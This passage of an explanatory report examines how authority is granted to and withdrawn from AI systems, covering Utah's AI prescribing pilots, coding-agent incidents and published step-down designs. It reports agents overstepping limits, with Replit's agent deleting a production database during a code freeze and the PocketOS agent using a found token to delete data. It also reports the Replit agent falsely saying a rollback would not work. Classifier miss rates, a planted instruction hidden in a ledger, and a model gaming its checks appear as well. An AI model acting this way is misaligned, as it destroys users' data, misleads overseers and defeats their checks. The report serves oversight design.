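The medical licensing board's complaint about procedure is stronger. A hospital's board must hear from its medical staff before it grants privileges, but Utah consulted only individual clinicians, not the licensing board, before launching the pilot. The state has since formed a working group with the licensing board, which now gives feedback on new proposals.

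### Two drugs removed

On 6 May, about two weeks after refusing to suspend the pilot, the AI office proposed several changes to it. It recommended removing flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, it proposed questions about bleeding before each renewal, a visit to a physician after about 90 days, and physician reviews twice a year after that. It also wanted Doctronic to drop a clause in its terms of service that denied liability for malpractice, and not to apply a damages cap that could be as low as $200.

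The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists one drug as removed and an independent evaluation as under way. The office's FAQ now lists two removals, flecainide and butalbital (a sedative used in some headache tablets). In hospital terms, the state withdrew individual privileges and left the rest in place. Its published reason for removing flecainide was the drug's risk, which members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had raised, and it did not cite any error by the system.

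In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the medical board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. The pilot was still in its first phase about seven months after it began, although Doctronic expected to move to automated renewals soon. The pilot's initial term ran until October 2026, and the state must make a new decision before extending it.

### Legion Health and Nolla Health

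Utah set numerical targets in its agreement with a second company, Legion Health. Legion's system renews prescriptions for psychiatric maintenance drugs such as common antidepressants, but not antipsychotics or benzodiazepines. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with more than 98% of its decisions over the first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000. The system must hand the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy.

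Nolla Health's pilot, which the state announced in October 2026, goes further because the AI issues first prescriptions as well as refills. The AI treats adults with mild or moderate acne and can prescribe only approved topical treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the pilot runs until 5 October 2027.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
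|---|---|---|---|
| What the system may do | Renew nearly 200 common drugs | Renew certain psychiatric drugs | Start and refill skin treatments for acne |
| Physician approves first | 250 patients, later changed to 250 prescriptions per medication group | 250 requests | 100 patients |
| Physician reviews every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | A stage covering 500 patients |
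| Later checks | 5 to 10% each month | Random sample each month | Sample each week |
| Agreement required | No figure in the agreement | More than 98%, then more than 99% | At least 95%, under the state's general rules for such pilots |

The state's general rules for pilots that start new treatments differ from this account of Nolla's pilot. The office's FAQ describes a first stage in which two independent physicians approve each prescription, a second with weekly reviews, and a third with monthly samples of at least 10%. ASCO AI in Oncology mentions one physician, daily reviews in the second stage, and weekly samples in the third. Nolla's own terms may differ from the general rules.

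Those general rules include the step-down that Doctronic's agreement lacks. A company must report any critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event within 24 hours. Automatic prescribing then pauses immediately, and physicians go back to reviewing every prescription.

This interim restriction disrupts patients' care less than a shutdown would, since they can still get treatment through a physician. But the company needs enough physicians ready to take over. If Nolla's system were issuing 1,000 prescriptions a day and each review took two minutes, the company would need about 33 hours of physicians' time every day, or 67 if two physicians had to approve each prescription.

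The trigger is also better suited to sudden disasters than to gradual decline. If the agreement rate fell from 97% to 90% over several months without a severe injury, the rule would not apply. The FAQ also gives no condition for restoring automatic prescribing after a pause, so officials would have to decide case by case when an investigation had found enough to resume it.

### Testing the 98% threshold

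Legion's first target allows at most four disagreements in 250 requests, since five would make the agreement rate exactly 98%. Suppose physicians would disagree with a proportion *p* of the system's decisions in the long run. If the cases are independent, the chance of passing is the sum, for *k* from 0 to 4, of

C(250, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the 250 requests produce a disagreement. The second target allows at most nine disagreements in 1,000 requests, and the same method gives the chance of meeting it.

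| True disagreement rate | Chance of passing the first 250 | Chance of passing the next 1,000 | Chance of passing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% | 96% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% | 41% |
| 2% | 44% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 3% | 13% | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| 5% | 0.5% | Almost zero | Almost zero |

A system with a true disagreement rate of 3%, which is worse than the target allows, would pass the first phase about 13% of the time. One with a rate of 1% would fail about 11% of the time. The first phase is therefore good at stopping very poor systems but much less reliable for those near the target.

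The second phase would catch almost every system with a 3% disagreement rate that passed the first, but by then patients would be getting renewals that no physician had approved. On average, such a system would reach its tenth disagreement, which guarantees failure, after about 333 requests. If physicians kept up with the reviews and the state then required their approval again, they would review the other 667 requests before any renewal. Waiting for the full 1,000 would produce about 20 more disputed renewals without changing the result.

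Neither of Doctronic's published agreement figures, 91% and 97%, would meet Legion's first target. Only the 97% would meet Nolla's 95% target, so how a company counts agreement can matter as much as the target. Nolla's own figure, that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations before the pilot, would also fall short of Legion's first target.

Many doctors might fail Legion's test too. According to the state's slides, Doctronic's reviewers agreed with the system about as often as they agreed with each other. If two physicians agree on 91% of renewals, a physician who took the AI's place would have almost no chance of reaching Legion's 98% target. That target is realistic only if the cases are simple or if reviewers accept any reasonable decision, including one they wouldn't have made. Legion's narrow list of drugs may help keep the cases simple. A company can also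 raise its agreement rate by escalating every difficult case, which is safe for patients but leaves the system's judgement in those cases untested.

An agreement rate also gives every disagreement the same weight. A physician who would have preferred another blood test counts as much as one who spots a dangerous drug interaction. The rules for pilots like Nolla's therefore also require zero missed hard stops, meaning cases in which the system should have handed the patient to a human and didn't. That requirement is sensible but weaker than it seems. If only 10 of the first 300 patients needed a hard stop, catching all 10 would still be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a system that misses a quarter of such cases.

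### Licensing clinical AI

Bressman and colleagues (2025) propose a more permanent arrangement: licensing clinical AI systems as clinicians are licensed. Hospitals and clinics would still grant each system local privileges, regulators could put it on probation, and its disciplinary record would be public. Utah has listed a similar idea among its long-term options, in which federal regulators would evaluate the system's training, the state would supervise a "digital residency", and the licensing division would enforce the rules afterwards.

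Probation would add the middle step that Doctronic's agreement lacks. A public record of any restrictions would also help other states. Doctronic has already spoken to regulators in Arizona, who would want to know if Utah had restricted the system. Patients could read the record too, which they can't do with the NPDB.

A licence might also settle who is accountable for a bad renewal. Utah's FAQ says that a licensed physician is responsible for every prescription and that the standards for physicians are "untouched". But in Doctronic's agreement, the licensing division promises not to discipline a physician who relies on the AI, serves only as the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. Once the system renews prescriptions on its own, a bad renewal might not lead to anyone losing a licence, though the patient could still sue the company and the state could end the pilot.

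One objection is that licensing the AI would make this worse by giving the company and its physicians something else to blame. Revoking the licence would deter only the company, because software has no career to lose as a physician does, and regulators can already penalise a company through fines, lawsuits and the loss of permission to operate. Supporters could reply that a licence need not replace any of those penalties, but the law would have to make that explicit.

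Deciding what the licence covers is also a problem, because a company can replace the model behind a product overnight, while a physician who learns a new technique remains the same person. Requiring a new examination for every update would slow safety repairs, but requiring none could leave a licence covering a system that nobody had examined.

A medical licence is also too broad for an AI prescriber. States can give physicians a general licence because medical school and residency test them across a wide range of problems. Nolla's reviews could support authority to treat acne with a short list of creams, but very little else. A licence based on such evidence would be much more like a single hospital privilege. Local privileging would still be useful, because a system that is safe in a clinic with full health records may be less safe in an app without them.

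Federal law could limit what a state licence permits. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device, whether it needed clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and whether a system that isn't a licensed human physician can prescribe at all. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah's renewal programme. The programme can continue for now, but the agency could change its position, and a state licence would not protect a company if it did.

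## Coding agents whose permissions were cut after damage

In July 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's production database, the live version that real users depend on, after the customer had told it to change nothing. Coding agents write software and run commands on a computer, and Replit's product builds apps from written instructions. Replit, Amazon and the hosting company Railway tightened their rules after something had gone wrong, whereas Utah decided how much authority to give its prescribing systems before they treated anyone.

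### Replit's deleted database

The customer, Jason Lemkin of the software business network SaaStr, had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody should change the software. He had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025). Both limits were only instructions. The agent was working on the development version of his app, but its permissions also let it change the production database, which held records on about 1,200 executives (Fortune, 2025).

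When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent described a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and said it had "panicked". It rated the damage at 95 out of 100, according to Tom's Hardware. It also told him a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. Lemkin tried one anyway and got his data back, as his post in LatestLY shows.

The agent's confession is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model asked to explain a mistake produces a plausible explanation that may have little to do with what led to the command. The agent's claim about the rollback was more dangerous than its talk of panic, because Lemkin could have lost the data for good if he had believed it.

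Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced changes on 20 July, two days after Lemkin's post. The company began automatically separating development databases from production ones, improved its rollback system and started work on a "planning-only" mode in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them. It also offered Lemkin a refund.

The separation applied to Replit's agents generally, not just to Lemkin's. It removed one permission but let them keep writing code, and it would have protected his data whatever caused the command. Replit therefore didn't need to finish an investigation before acting, and it had no reason to restore the permission afterwards. Hospitals seldom have such an easy option, because a surgeon can't try an operation on a copy of the patient first.

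### Amazon's December outage

In December 2025 an outage affected Cost Explorer, the Amazon Web Services (AWS) tool for tracking cloud spending. The Financial Times reported the following February that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption. The newspaper's anonymous sources, as quoted by TechTarget, said Kiro had determined that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment". Gizmodo adds that Amazon treated Kiro as an extension of the engineer using it, so the agent had the engineer's permissions and needed nobody else's approval.

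Amazon published a rebuttal on 20 February. It blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and argued that any developer tool or manual change could have caused the same problem. The outage affected one service in one of Amazon's 39 regions, and no customer had contacted the company about it. Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

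The two accounts conflict less than the argument over them suggests, because in both, someone used an AI tool with more access than the job needed. Amazon is right that a careless person with the same role could have done the same damage, but the role explains only why the deletion was possible. If the Financial Times' sources are right, the agent also chose a drastic solution, and Amazon doesn't address that choice in its statement.

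The newspaper's sources described at least two outages, but Amazon called the claim of a second AWS event "entirely false". They may partly disagree about what counts as an AWS event, since Gizmodo reports that the other incident did not affect any AWS service that customers use.

Amazon's new safeguards included mandatory peer review for production access, which requires engineers to get approval whether or not they use AI. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that this review was not mandatory before. Amazon probably investigated the incident, since it says it examines incidents through a long-standing process called Correction of Error, but its statement doesn't mention Kiro losing any permissions during the investigation.

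### Amazon's retail outages

Amazon's shopping website then had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026. One locked shoppers out of checkout and their account information for six hours. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, describes an internal document that listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a longer run of incidents. Someone deleted the phrase before managers were due to discuss it, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions.

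The newspaper also reported a new rule requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, as described in The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Amazon denied introducing any new approval requirement for engineers who use AI tools. It said the outages were unrelated to one another, that only one involved an AI tool, and that none involved code written by AI.

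NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a broader 90-day "code safety reset" that covered 335 critical systems and required two reviews of every change. If that rule applied to all engineers, Amazon could truthfully deny having singled out those who used AI. The reset would also have an end date, which many hospital restrictions lack.

Amazon called the cause of the one incident involving AI "unrelated to AI", but it said in the same statement that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. That advice was surely part of the cause, even if Amazon's systems then let a small mistake spread too far.

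Cutting the AI tool's permissions would not have prevented that outage, because a person made the change. A second engineer might have prevented it, but only one who knew that the wiki was out of date.

### The PocketOS post-mortem

A deletion in April 2026 is better documented, because both the customer and its hosting company published accounts. The customer, PocketOS, makes software for rental businesses and was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task, the agent found an access token on a developer's machine and used it to delete the volume (a unit of storage) that held PocketOS's production database.

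Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that his team had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could also delete production data. Railway, the hosting company, stored the backups in the same volume as the data, so one command deleted both. The most recent backup PocketOS could recover by itself was three months old. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the outage lasted 30 hours.

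Abdelwahab, writing on Railway's blog, confirms that the agent found a long-lived token and reports that Railway later recovered all the data. Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API, which scripts and agents use, deleted volumes immediately. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that users now have 48 hours to undo API deletions too.

The change applies to everyone who uses the interface, including people and ordinary scripts. They can all still delete a volume, but someone who notices a bad deletion the next morning can reverse it, which makes retrospective review useful. The change doesn't prevent irreversible harm, such as sending customers' records to a stranger, and it doesn't reduce the access of tokens that have too much.

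The cause can be harder to identify when the agent's operator also made mistakes. In February 2026 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wiped the production systems of DataTalks.Club, a programming-course site. Grigorev, the operator, writes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that he lost two and a half years of students' work for about a day, until AWS restored it. Fortune (2026) reports that a setup mistake on his new laptop had led the software to misidentify which systems were real. Claude had also advised him against putting two sites on the same infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware. A reviewer could reasonably blame Grigorev more than the agent, but requiring a person to confirm each deletion would have been sensible either way. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* reports that he has since added guardrails, which restrict only his own use of the agent.

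### Restricting access for everyone

None of the companies' announced changes singled out the agent that had done the damage.

| Incident | What changed | Whom it affected | Cause identified by the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Development work no longer reaches production databases | Replit's agents generally | The agent could reach production data from development |
| AWS Cost Explorer | Peer review for production access | Engineers, with or without AI | A misconfigured role |
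| Amazon's shopping site | Two reviews of each change for 90 days, according to press reports | Engineers working on 335 systems | Unrelated faults, one of which followed bad advice from an AI tool |
| PocketOS | 48 hours to undo a deletion | Everyone using Railway's interface | A long-lived token and a command that took effect immediately |

Suspending one agent would have achieved little, because the next session could start with the same model and permissions, and thousands of other customers might be running identical copies. Fixing the permission protects all of them at once. It also avoids the hardest question in a hospital's review, which is when to let a possibly innocent person return to work.

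However, this approach makes more work for everyone else. If each of Amazon's 335 systems had five changes a week, and the reset added a 20-minute review to each change, engineers would spend about 560 hours a week on the extra reviews, roughly the full-time work of 14 people. Most of the changes they checked would be harmless.

### A restriction within one session

Claude Code can also restrict a single agent while it works. Its auto mode uses a classifier to judge actions that would otherwise need a person's approval. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026 and has since extended it to other plans.

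Anthropic describes the order in which the software decides on an action:

1. If the user has already written a rule that allows or forbids the action, that rule usually settles it.
2. The agent may generally read files and edit those in its own project without further checks.
3. Almost everything else goes to the classifier, which blocks actions such as deploying to production or destroying files that existed before the session.

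The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's reasons for them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that an agent might otherwise persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already approved something. Withholding the agent's reasons seems wise, given Replit's false statement about the rollback.

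When the classifier refuses an action, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer way to do the job. If the classifier refuses three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the software asks the user about further actions. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action they were asked about. Users can't change either threshold.

This step-down has a clear trigger and affects only the session in which the refusals occurred. However, the user can restore the agent's authority with one click, without reading the list of refused actions and without anyone finding out why the classifier kept refusing. By comparison, Poliner's hospital wanted an outside review of 30 cases after restoring his privileges.

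Some agents run with nobody present to approve their actions. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that the software would end such a session once refusals reached a threshold. According to its current documentation, the agent keeps working, although the refused action still doesn't run. Repeated refusals therefore no longer reduce the agent's authority in those sessions, unless the operator has arranged another way to get approval.

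The classifier is also meant to enforce limits that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push" (meaning don't upload code). Lemkin's code freeze was a limit of this kind. But Anthropic warns that a limit can be lost if the software shortens a long conversation and drops the message that stated it. A user who needs a guarantee has to write a rule that blocks the action.

### How often the classifier is wrong

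Anthropic published these error rates for auto mode in March 2026.

| Actions tested | Sample | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from its employees' sessions | 10,000 | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | 52 | 17% missed |
| Invented attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for cases like PocketOS, but it comes from a very small sample. With about nine misses in 52 actions, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

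Three refusals in a row are a good reason to ask a person but weak evidence that the agent is dangerous, because wrongful refusals tend to come together. Anthropic says repeated refusals usually mean the classifier lacks information, such as which servers belong to the user's company. If wrongful refusals were independent, they would rarely trigger the pause. If each action had a 0.4% chance of being wrongly refused, the chance that any given three in a row would all be wrongly refused is 0.004³, or about 1 in 16 million, and the session would reach 20 refusals after about 5,000 actions on average.

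The pause can also come too late. If the classifier has an independent 17% chance of missing each dangerous action, it will stop all of the first three only 57% of the time (0.83³). In the other 43% of cases, at least one gets through before the third consecutive refusal.

Auto mode did much worse in an independent stress test. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that it missed 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority (81%) and wrongly blocked 22 of 111 that didn't (20%). The testers designed their scenarios to vary how much damage an action could do, and the agent ran on an older model, so the 81% is not an estimate for everyday use. But the test's figures imply that a better classifier would not have stopped 51 of the 115 missed actions, because auto mode allows actions of that type without sending them to the classifier.

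### Returning control to a person

The pause helps only if the person who takes over pays attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and those who had already answered at least 50 requests refused it about 5% of the time. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

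Having a person check every command as well would have added little, because testers caught only six commands that auto mode allowed. Together, the two would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%.

The testers were not working on their own projects, and an engineer whose company's database was at risk would probably be more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make auto mode the default. Even so, the study points to a possible weakness in any step-down that relies on human approval. When auto mode pauses, a human reviewer makes the decision, and that reviewer may be much worse than the classifier at spotting danger.

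A request that follows three refusals may get more attention than the fiftieth routine request. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of ordinary permission requests, so they don't approve everything automatically. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Cloudflare's Agent Access Model

The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare has proposed a design in which an agent can lose permissions during a task, but nobody can restore them or grant new ones. Silverlock calls this the Trust Ratchet in *The Agent Access Model*. The operator decides in advance which events will reduce the agent's permissions and which permissions each event will remove.

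Silverlock gives the example of an agent that checks a company's accounts every night. It starts with permission, lasting ten minutes, to fetch a report from a payment processor, read two ledgers, contact the processor's support desk and post a summary to the finance team. The report contains protected data, so before the agent can see it, the system removes the agent's access to the processor and the support desk. The agent gets the report only if every component that enforces the limits confirms the change.

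One of the ledgers contains a planted instruction to send the full account history to the support desk. The agent tries to obey, but it no longer has permission to send it, and a separate network control would block a direct connection. The agent can still post its summary, which has a fixed format that doesn't allow free text.

Under this restriction, the agent loses permissions because it has read something sensitive, which is part of its job, and not because anyone suspects it of misbehaving. A hospital might similarly keep a nurse who has been treating a highly infectious patient away from newborns for the rest of her shift, without thinking she had done anything wrong. The design therefore needs no classifier to detect misbehavior and no investigation before the agent's next task.

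The operator could remove the billing agent's access to outside email as soon as the agent opened a treatment record. A planted instruction could then no longer make the agent email the record to a stranger. But the agent could still issue the $4,000 refund unless the operator had also limited refunds.

The Trust Ratchet is mainly meant to stop leaks, so other parts of Silverlock's design would matter more in a case like PocketOS. Each agent would get a temporary credential that covered only its task, and the network would refuse connections to services the task didn't need. An agent that couldn't connect to Railway could do little with a domain token left on a laptop. The proposal is a reference architecture, and Silverlock reports no trial of how often it would prevent harm or block legitimate work. He accepts that a broad policy would stop harmless actions too, and that data could still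 leak through an approved destination.

If the agent needs a permission it has lost, someone must authorise a new task. People could come to do this as reflexively as they approve requests in Claude Code, but any protected data carried into the new task would keep its classification unless someone had authorised a lower one, so the task would begin with the restrictions already in place.

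## Published designs that lower an agent's authority automatically

In a design called the Digital Apprentice, an agent loses authority automatically when its work gets worse, but regains it only with new evidence and a person's recorded approval. Five other published designs lower an agent's authority without waiting for a person to decide. These designs let authority rise again, usually more slowly than it fell, whereas Cloudflare's Trust Ratchet never restores a permission during a task. The evidence for them is thin. Published tests exist for only one design's rule for lowering authority, and those tests used a simulation with no AI agent.

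### Why authority falls faster than it rises

Suppose the billing agent issues 20 refunds a day. If it is faulty, it gets 5% of them wrong, which costs the clinic $4,000 a day. Paying an employee to approve every refund costs $100 a day, so the approval gate is worth its cost whenever the chance that the agent is faulty exceeds 2.5%. One refund to a patient who had paid nothing could easily raise that chance from 1% to 50%, so the clinic should add the gate immediately after such a refund.

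Correct refunds lower the chance of a fault much more slowly than errors raise it. If a sound agent never makes a mistake, each correct refund multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.95. Starting from even odds, it takes 72 correct refunds in a row, or almost four days, to bring the chance below 2.5%. The clinic can therefore use the same standard for adding and removing the gate and still restrict the agent much faster than it restores the agent's authority, because one error is much stronger evidence than one correct refund.

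This works only if somebody checks the 72 refunds, and if they resemble the one that went wrong.

### Separate authority for each skill

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, describe an agent that learns one professional's way of working and earns authority separately for each skill. After a period of observation, a person may allow it to start drafting. To rise further, it has to meet these conditions:

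1. people corrected a smaller share of its latest batch of outputs than of the batch three earlier;
2. that share is no higher than a fixed limit;
3. enough of the outputs pass an automatic quality score, if a validated one exists;
4. a person has recorded their approval.

The skill drops to a lower level automatically if the correction rate exceeds another limit, or if the system is too uncertain because the work is unlike what it has seen before. To regain the higher level, the agent must meet the conditions again and receive a new approval. The paper doesn't set the limits or the batch size.

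The requirement to improve is a weak test. Suppose each of an agent's outputs always has a 5% chance of needing correction, and each batch contains 20 outputs. The latest batch would have fewer corrections than the batch three before it about a third of the time, just by luck. An agent that needed no corrections in either batch would fail the test, because the number of corrections can't fall below zero.

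The correction rate also doesn't measure how serious an error is. A mistaken $4,000 refund counts the same as a misspelled name, so one such refund in a batch of 50 would raise the rate by only two percentage points.

Tired reviewers also make the agent look better. Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If reviewers caught the billing agent's errors at that rate, and the agent got 10% of its refunds wrong, the recorded correction rate would be about 1.4%. Weber and Taneja recognise this danger and recommend periodic seeded checks, in which someone plants known errors to see whether reviewers catch them.

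*The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) also attaches authority to skills. For example, a sales agent might be free to assess new leads but only allowed to draft contract terms.

| What the agent may do | Digital Apprentice | Agentic Company OS |
|---|---|---|
| Observe only | Pre-L0 | No equivalent |
| Draft, with no outside effect | L0 | Shadow |
| Act once a person approves | L1 | Assist |
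| Act alone while a person checks a sample | No equivalent | Autonomous-sampled |
| Act alone | L2, with continuous monitoring | Full, with audits afterwards |

The sampled level fills a gap in the Digital Apprentice. At L2, a person steps in only for exceptions, so there may be few corrections to count when the agent has the most authority. Reviewing a regular sample of the agent's work would keep producing corrections.

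In the Agentic Company OS, a controller that follows fixed rules may lower a skill's level after a "severe regression", but only a person may raise it. Larsen and Moghaddam don't define a severe regression, and they leave open how other results should change the level. The $4,000 refund would probably count as a severe regression, though refunds above a set amount would need approval whatever the agent's level.

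The design's strongest feature is how it enforces the levels. The company stores them in files that its AI agents can't edit, and ordinary code checks the level each time an agent tries to act on an outside system. Each change leaves a dated, signed record. An agent that misunderstood or ignored its instructions still couldn't raise its own authority unless someone bypassed these controls.

After a false alarm, a manager using the Agentic Company OS can restore the agent's level as soon as they recognise the mistake, but in the Digital Apprentice the evidence has to build up again. If each batch held 50 refunds and the count restarted after a demotion, the agent would need four batches, or 200 refunds, before the latest batch could be compared with the one three earlier. At two minutes a refund, an employee would spend almost seven hours approving them.

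Neither paper tests a promotion or a demotion. *The Agentic Company OS* is a position paper with no experiments. Weber and Taneja ran a small pilot in which one language model wrote answers and another scored them. When requests moved to an unfamiliar topic, the average score was 0.930 out of 1, but the score for giving a clear next step was 0.770. Changing how the system generated its answers raised the next-step score to 0.905. The pilot shows that an average can hide a specific weakness, but it doesn't show whether the agent would lose authority at the right time.

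### Hospital software with a circuit breaker

*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) applies automatic step-down to hospital coordination, such as finding a nursing facility for a patient who is ready to leave. A language model proposes each action. Separate software, which relies mainly on fixed rules, approves it, returns it for revision, vetoes it or escalates it to a person.

At Level 0, the system only drafts. At Level 1, a person must approve each action, and at Level 2, the system may carry out defined, low-risk administrative tasks alone. The hospital grants a level for one type of task in one unit, under one version of the procedure. To earn more autonomy, the system needs a stable rate of blocked actions, few reversals and timely work. A committee reviews its Level 0 record before allowing it to move to Level 1.

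A circuit breaker lowers the agent's authority level automatically. An overdue task, a failed delivery or a cluster of vetoes should trigger it within seconds. The software assesses slower changes, such as a growing gap between patient groups, over a rolling window, normally a week. It uses a CUSUM (cumulative sum), like the charts for surgeons, so small declines can add up to an alarm. The hospital must set a new baseline whenever the model, rules or procedure changes.

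Too much agreement can also raise an alarm. If the checking software approves everything and nobody has recently changed the rules, the model may have learned to satisfy the checks without doing the work properly. Wu and colleagues track this partly with entropy, which measures how varied the verdicts are and is zero when they are all the same. But entropy can't distinguish 90% approvals and 10% vetoes from the reverse, so the hospital also needs to watch the approval rate.

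Wu and colleagues tested the software on synthetic patients and past hospital records, not in live care. They introduced five kinds of fault, such as a made-up policy or an out-of-date patient record. The software caught 91.1% of 1,000 faulty proposals based on synthetic patients and 87.4% of 500 based on hospital records. These figures are weak evidence of how it would handle unexpected faults, because the team chose faults that matched the software's checks.

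The circuit breaker for repeated vetoes acted less than half a millisecond after its condition was met. That speed doesn't show whether the condition is a good one, and the triggers for lowering autonomy have not yet been tested in live operation.

False alarms could be a serious problem. In a separate test of 674 transactions, the software approved none, partly because required forms were missing from the records. Only about a fifth of the escalations involved a violation serious enough to block the action. At five minutes per transaction, a person would have needed 56 hours to review them all. A hospital would need much better data, or different thresholds, before automatic step-down saved time.

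Clinicians who did not write the procedure help set those thresholds by judging a sample of cases, especially ones near the cutoff, which gives the hospital some independent evidence about the score. Wu and colleagues have proposed a trial at Duke University's hospitals that would start at Level 0 and then move to Level 1. Every outside action would still need human approval, so the trial would test the approval gate more directly than it would test Level 2 autonomy.

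### A score that reacts to sudden falls

Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, give the most complete rule of the six. Their policy, called TRAP, combines three estimates, each between 0 and 1, into a readiness score:

readiness = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk.

The score supports one of six levels of authority. The boundaries between them are 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80, so a score of 0.55 supports level 3 and one of 0.14 supports level 0. At each step, the policy does one of three things:

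- **Lower:** if readiness has fallen by more than 0.10 since the previous step, authority drops immediately to the level the new score supports, unless it is already that low.
- **Raise:** otherwise, if readiness is at least 0.05 above the top of the current level's range for three steps in a row, authority rises by one level.
- **Hold:** in every other case, authority stays where it is.

A large fall in readiness doesn't always reduce authority. If readiness drops from 0.77 to 0.66, the agent stays at level 4 because both scores are high enough for that level. No agent can earn level 5 under these settings, because promotion requires a score of 0.85 and the highest possible score, with perfect trust and stability and no risk, is 0.80.

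A rise in risk alone can also lower an agent's authority. If an agent moves to a task that raises risk from 0.20 to 0.75, its readiness drops by 0.11 even if its trust and stability hold steady. The agent may lose authority without having done anything wrong, which could be reasonable while a dangerous task lasts.

The restriction can outlast the danger, though. Suppose an agent at level 3 normally scores 0.54, and a faulty sensor reduces its score to 0.43 for one step, which drops it to level 2. The sensor recovers and the score returns to 0.54, but the agent needs three scores of at least 0.55 to regain level 3. It therefore stays restricted indefinitely because of one false reading, unless it performs better than it did before the fault.

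### A slow decline

TRAP's more dangerous weakness is that whether it lowers authority depends only on the latest change. In one example, an agent starts with a readiness of 0.77 and loses 0.09 at each step.

| Step | Readiness | Level the score supports | Level the agent holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.77 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 2 | 4 |
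| 5 | 0.32 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | 0.23 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 | 0.14 | 0 | 4 |

If the score had fallen from 0.77 to 0.14 in one step, the agent would have dropped to level 0 immediately. Because no single fall exceeds 0.10, the agent keeps level 4 and could stay there indefinitely with a score of 0.14.

Shihab and colleagues tested this weakness. They simulated 100 sequences of trust, stability and risk, each 100 steps long, with a decline at step 40 and a recovery from step 60. For comparison, they used a symmetric rule that needs three consecutive scores to lower authority as well as to raise it, and a policy that never changes the level. The table gives the average number of steps, out of the 20 between decline and recovery, in which the agent held more authority than its score supported.

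| How the decline happened | TRAP | Symmetric rule | Level never changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 0.81 | 9.79 | 19.85 |
| Over 5 steps | 18.92 | 10.12 | 19.05 |
| Over 10 steps | 18.15 | 10.28 | 17.89 |
| Over 20 steps | 15.89 | 9.85 | 15.41 |

TRAP did far better than the symmetric rule when the decline was sudden, but far worse when it was gradual. When the decline took 10 or 20 steps, TRAP did not lower authority in any of the 100 sequences. It did slightly worse than leaving the level unchanged, because in a few sequences it had raised the agent's authority before the decline began.

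Following a sudden decline, TRAP took an average of 10.72 recovery steps to give an agent its first promotion, compared with 17.14 for the symmetric rule. These figures don't measure the time to regain full authority. TRAP may have been faster partly because it had demoted some agents further, and promotion from a lower level requires a lower score. During recovery, 55.5% of TRAP's promotions came while trust was still below 0.60, compared with 48.0% for the symmetric rule.

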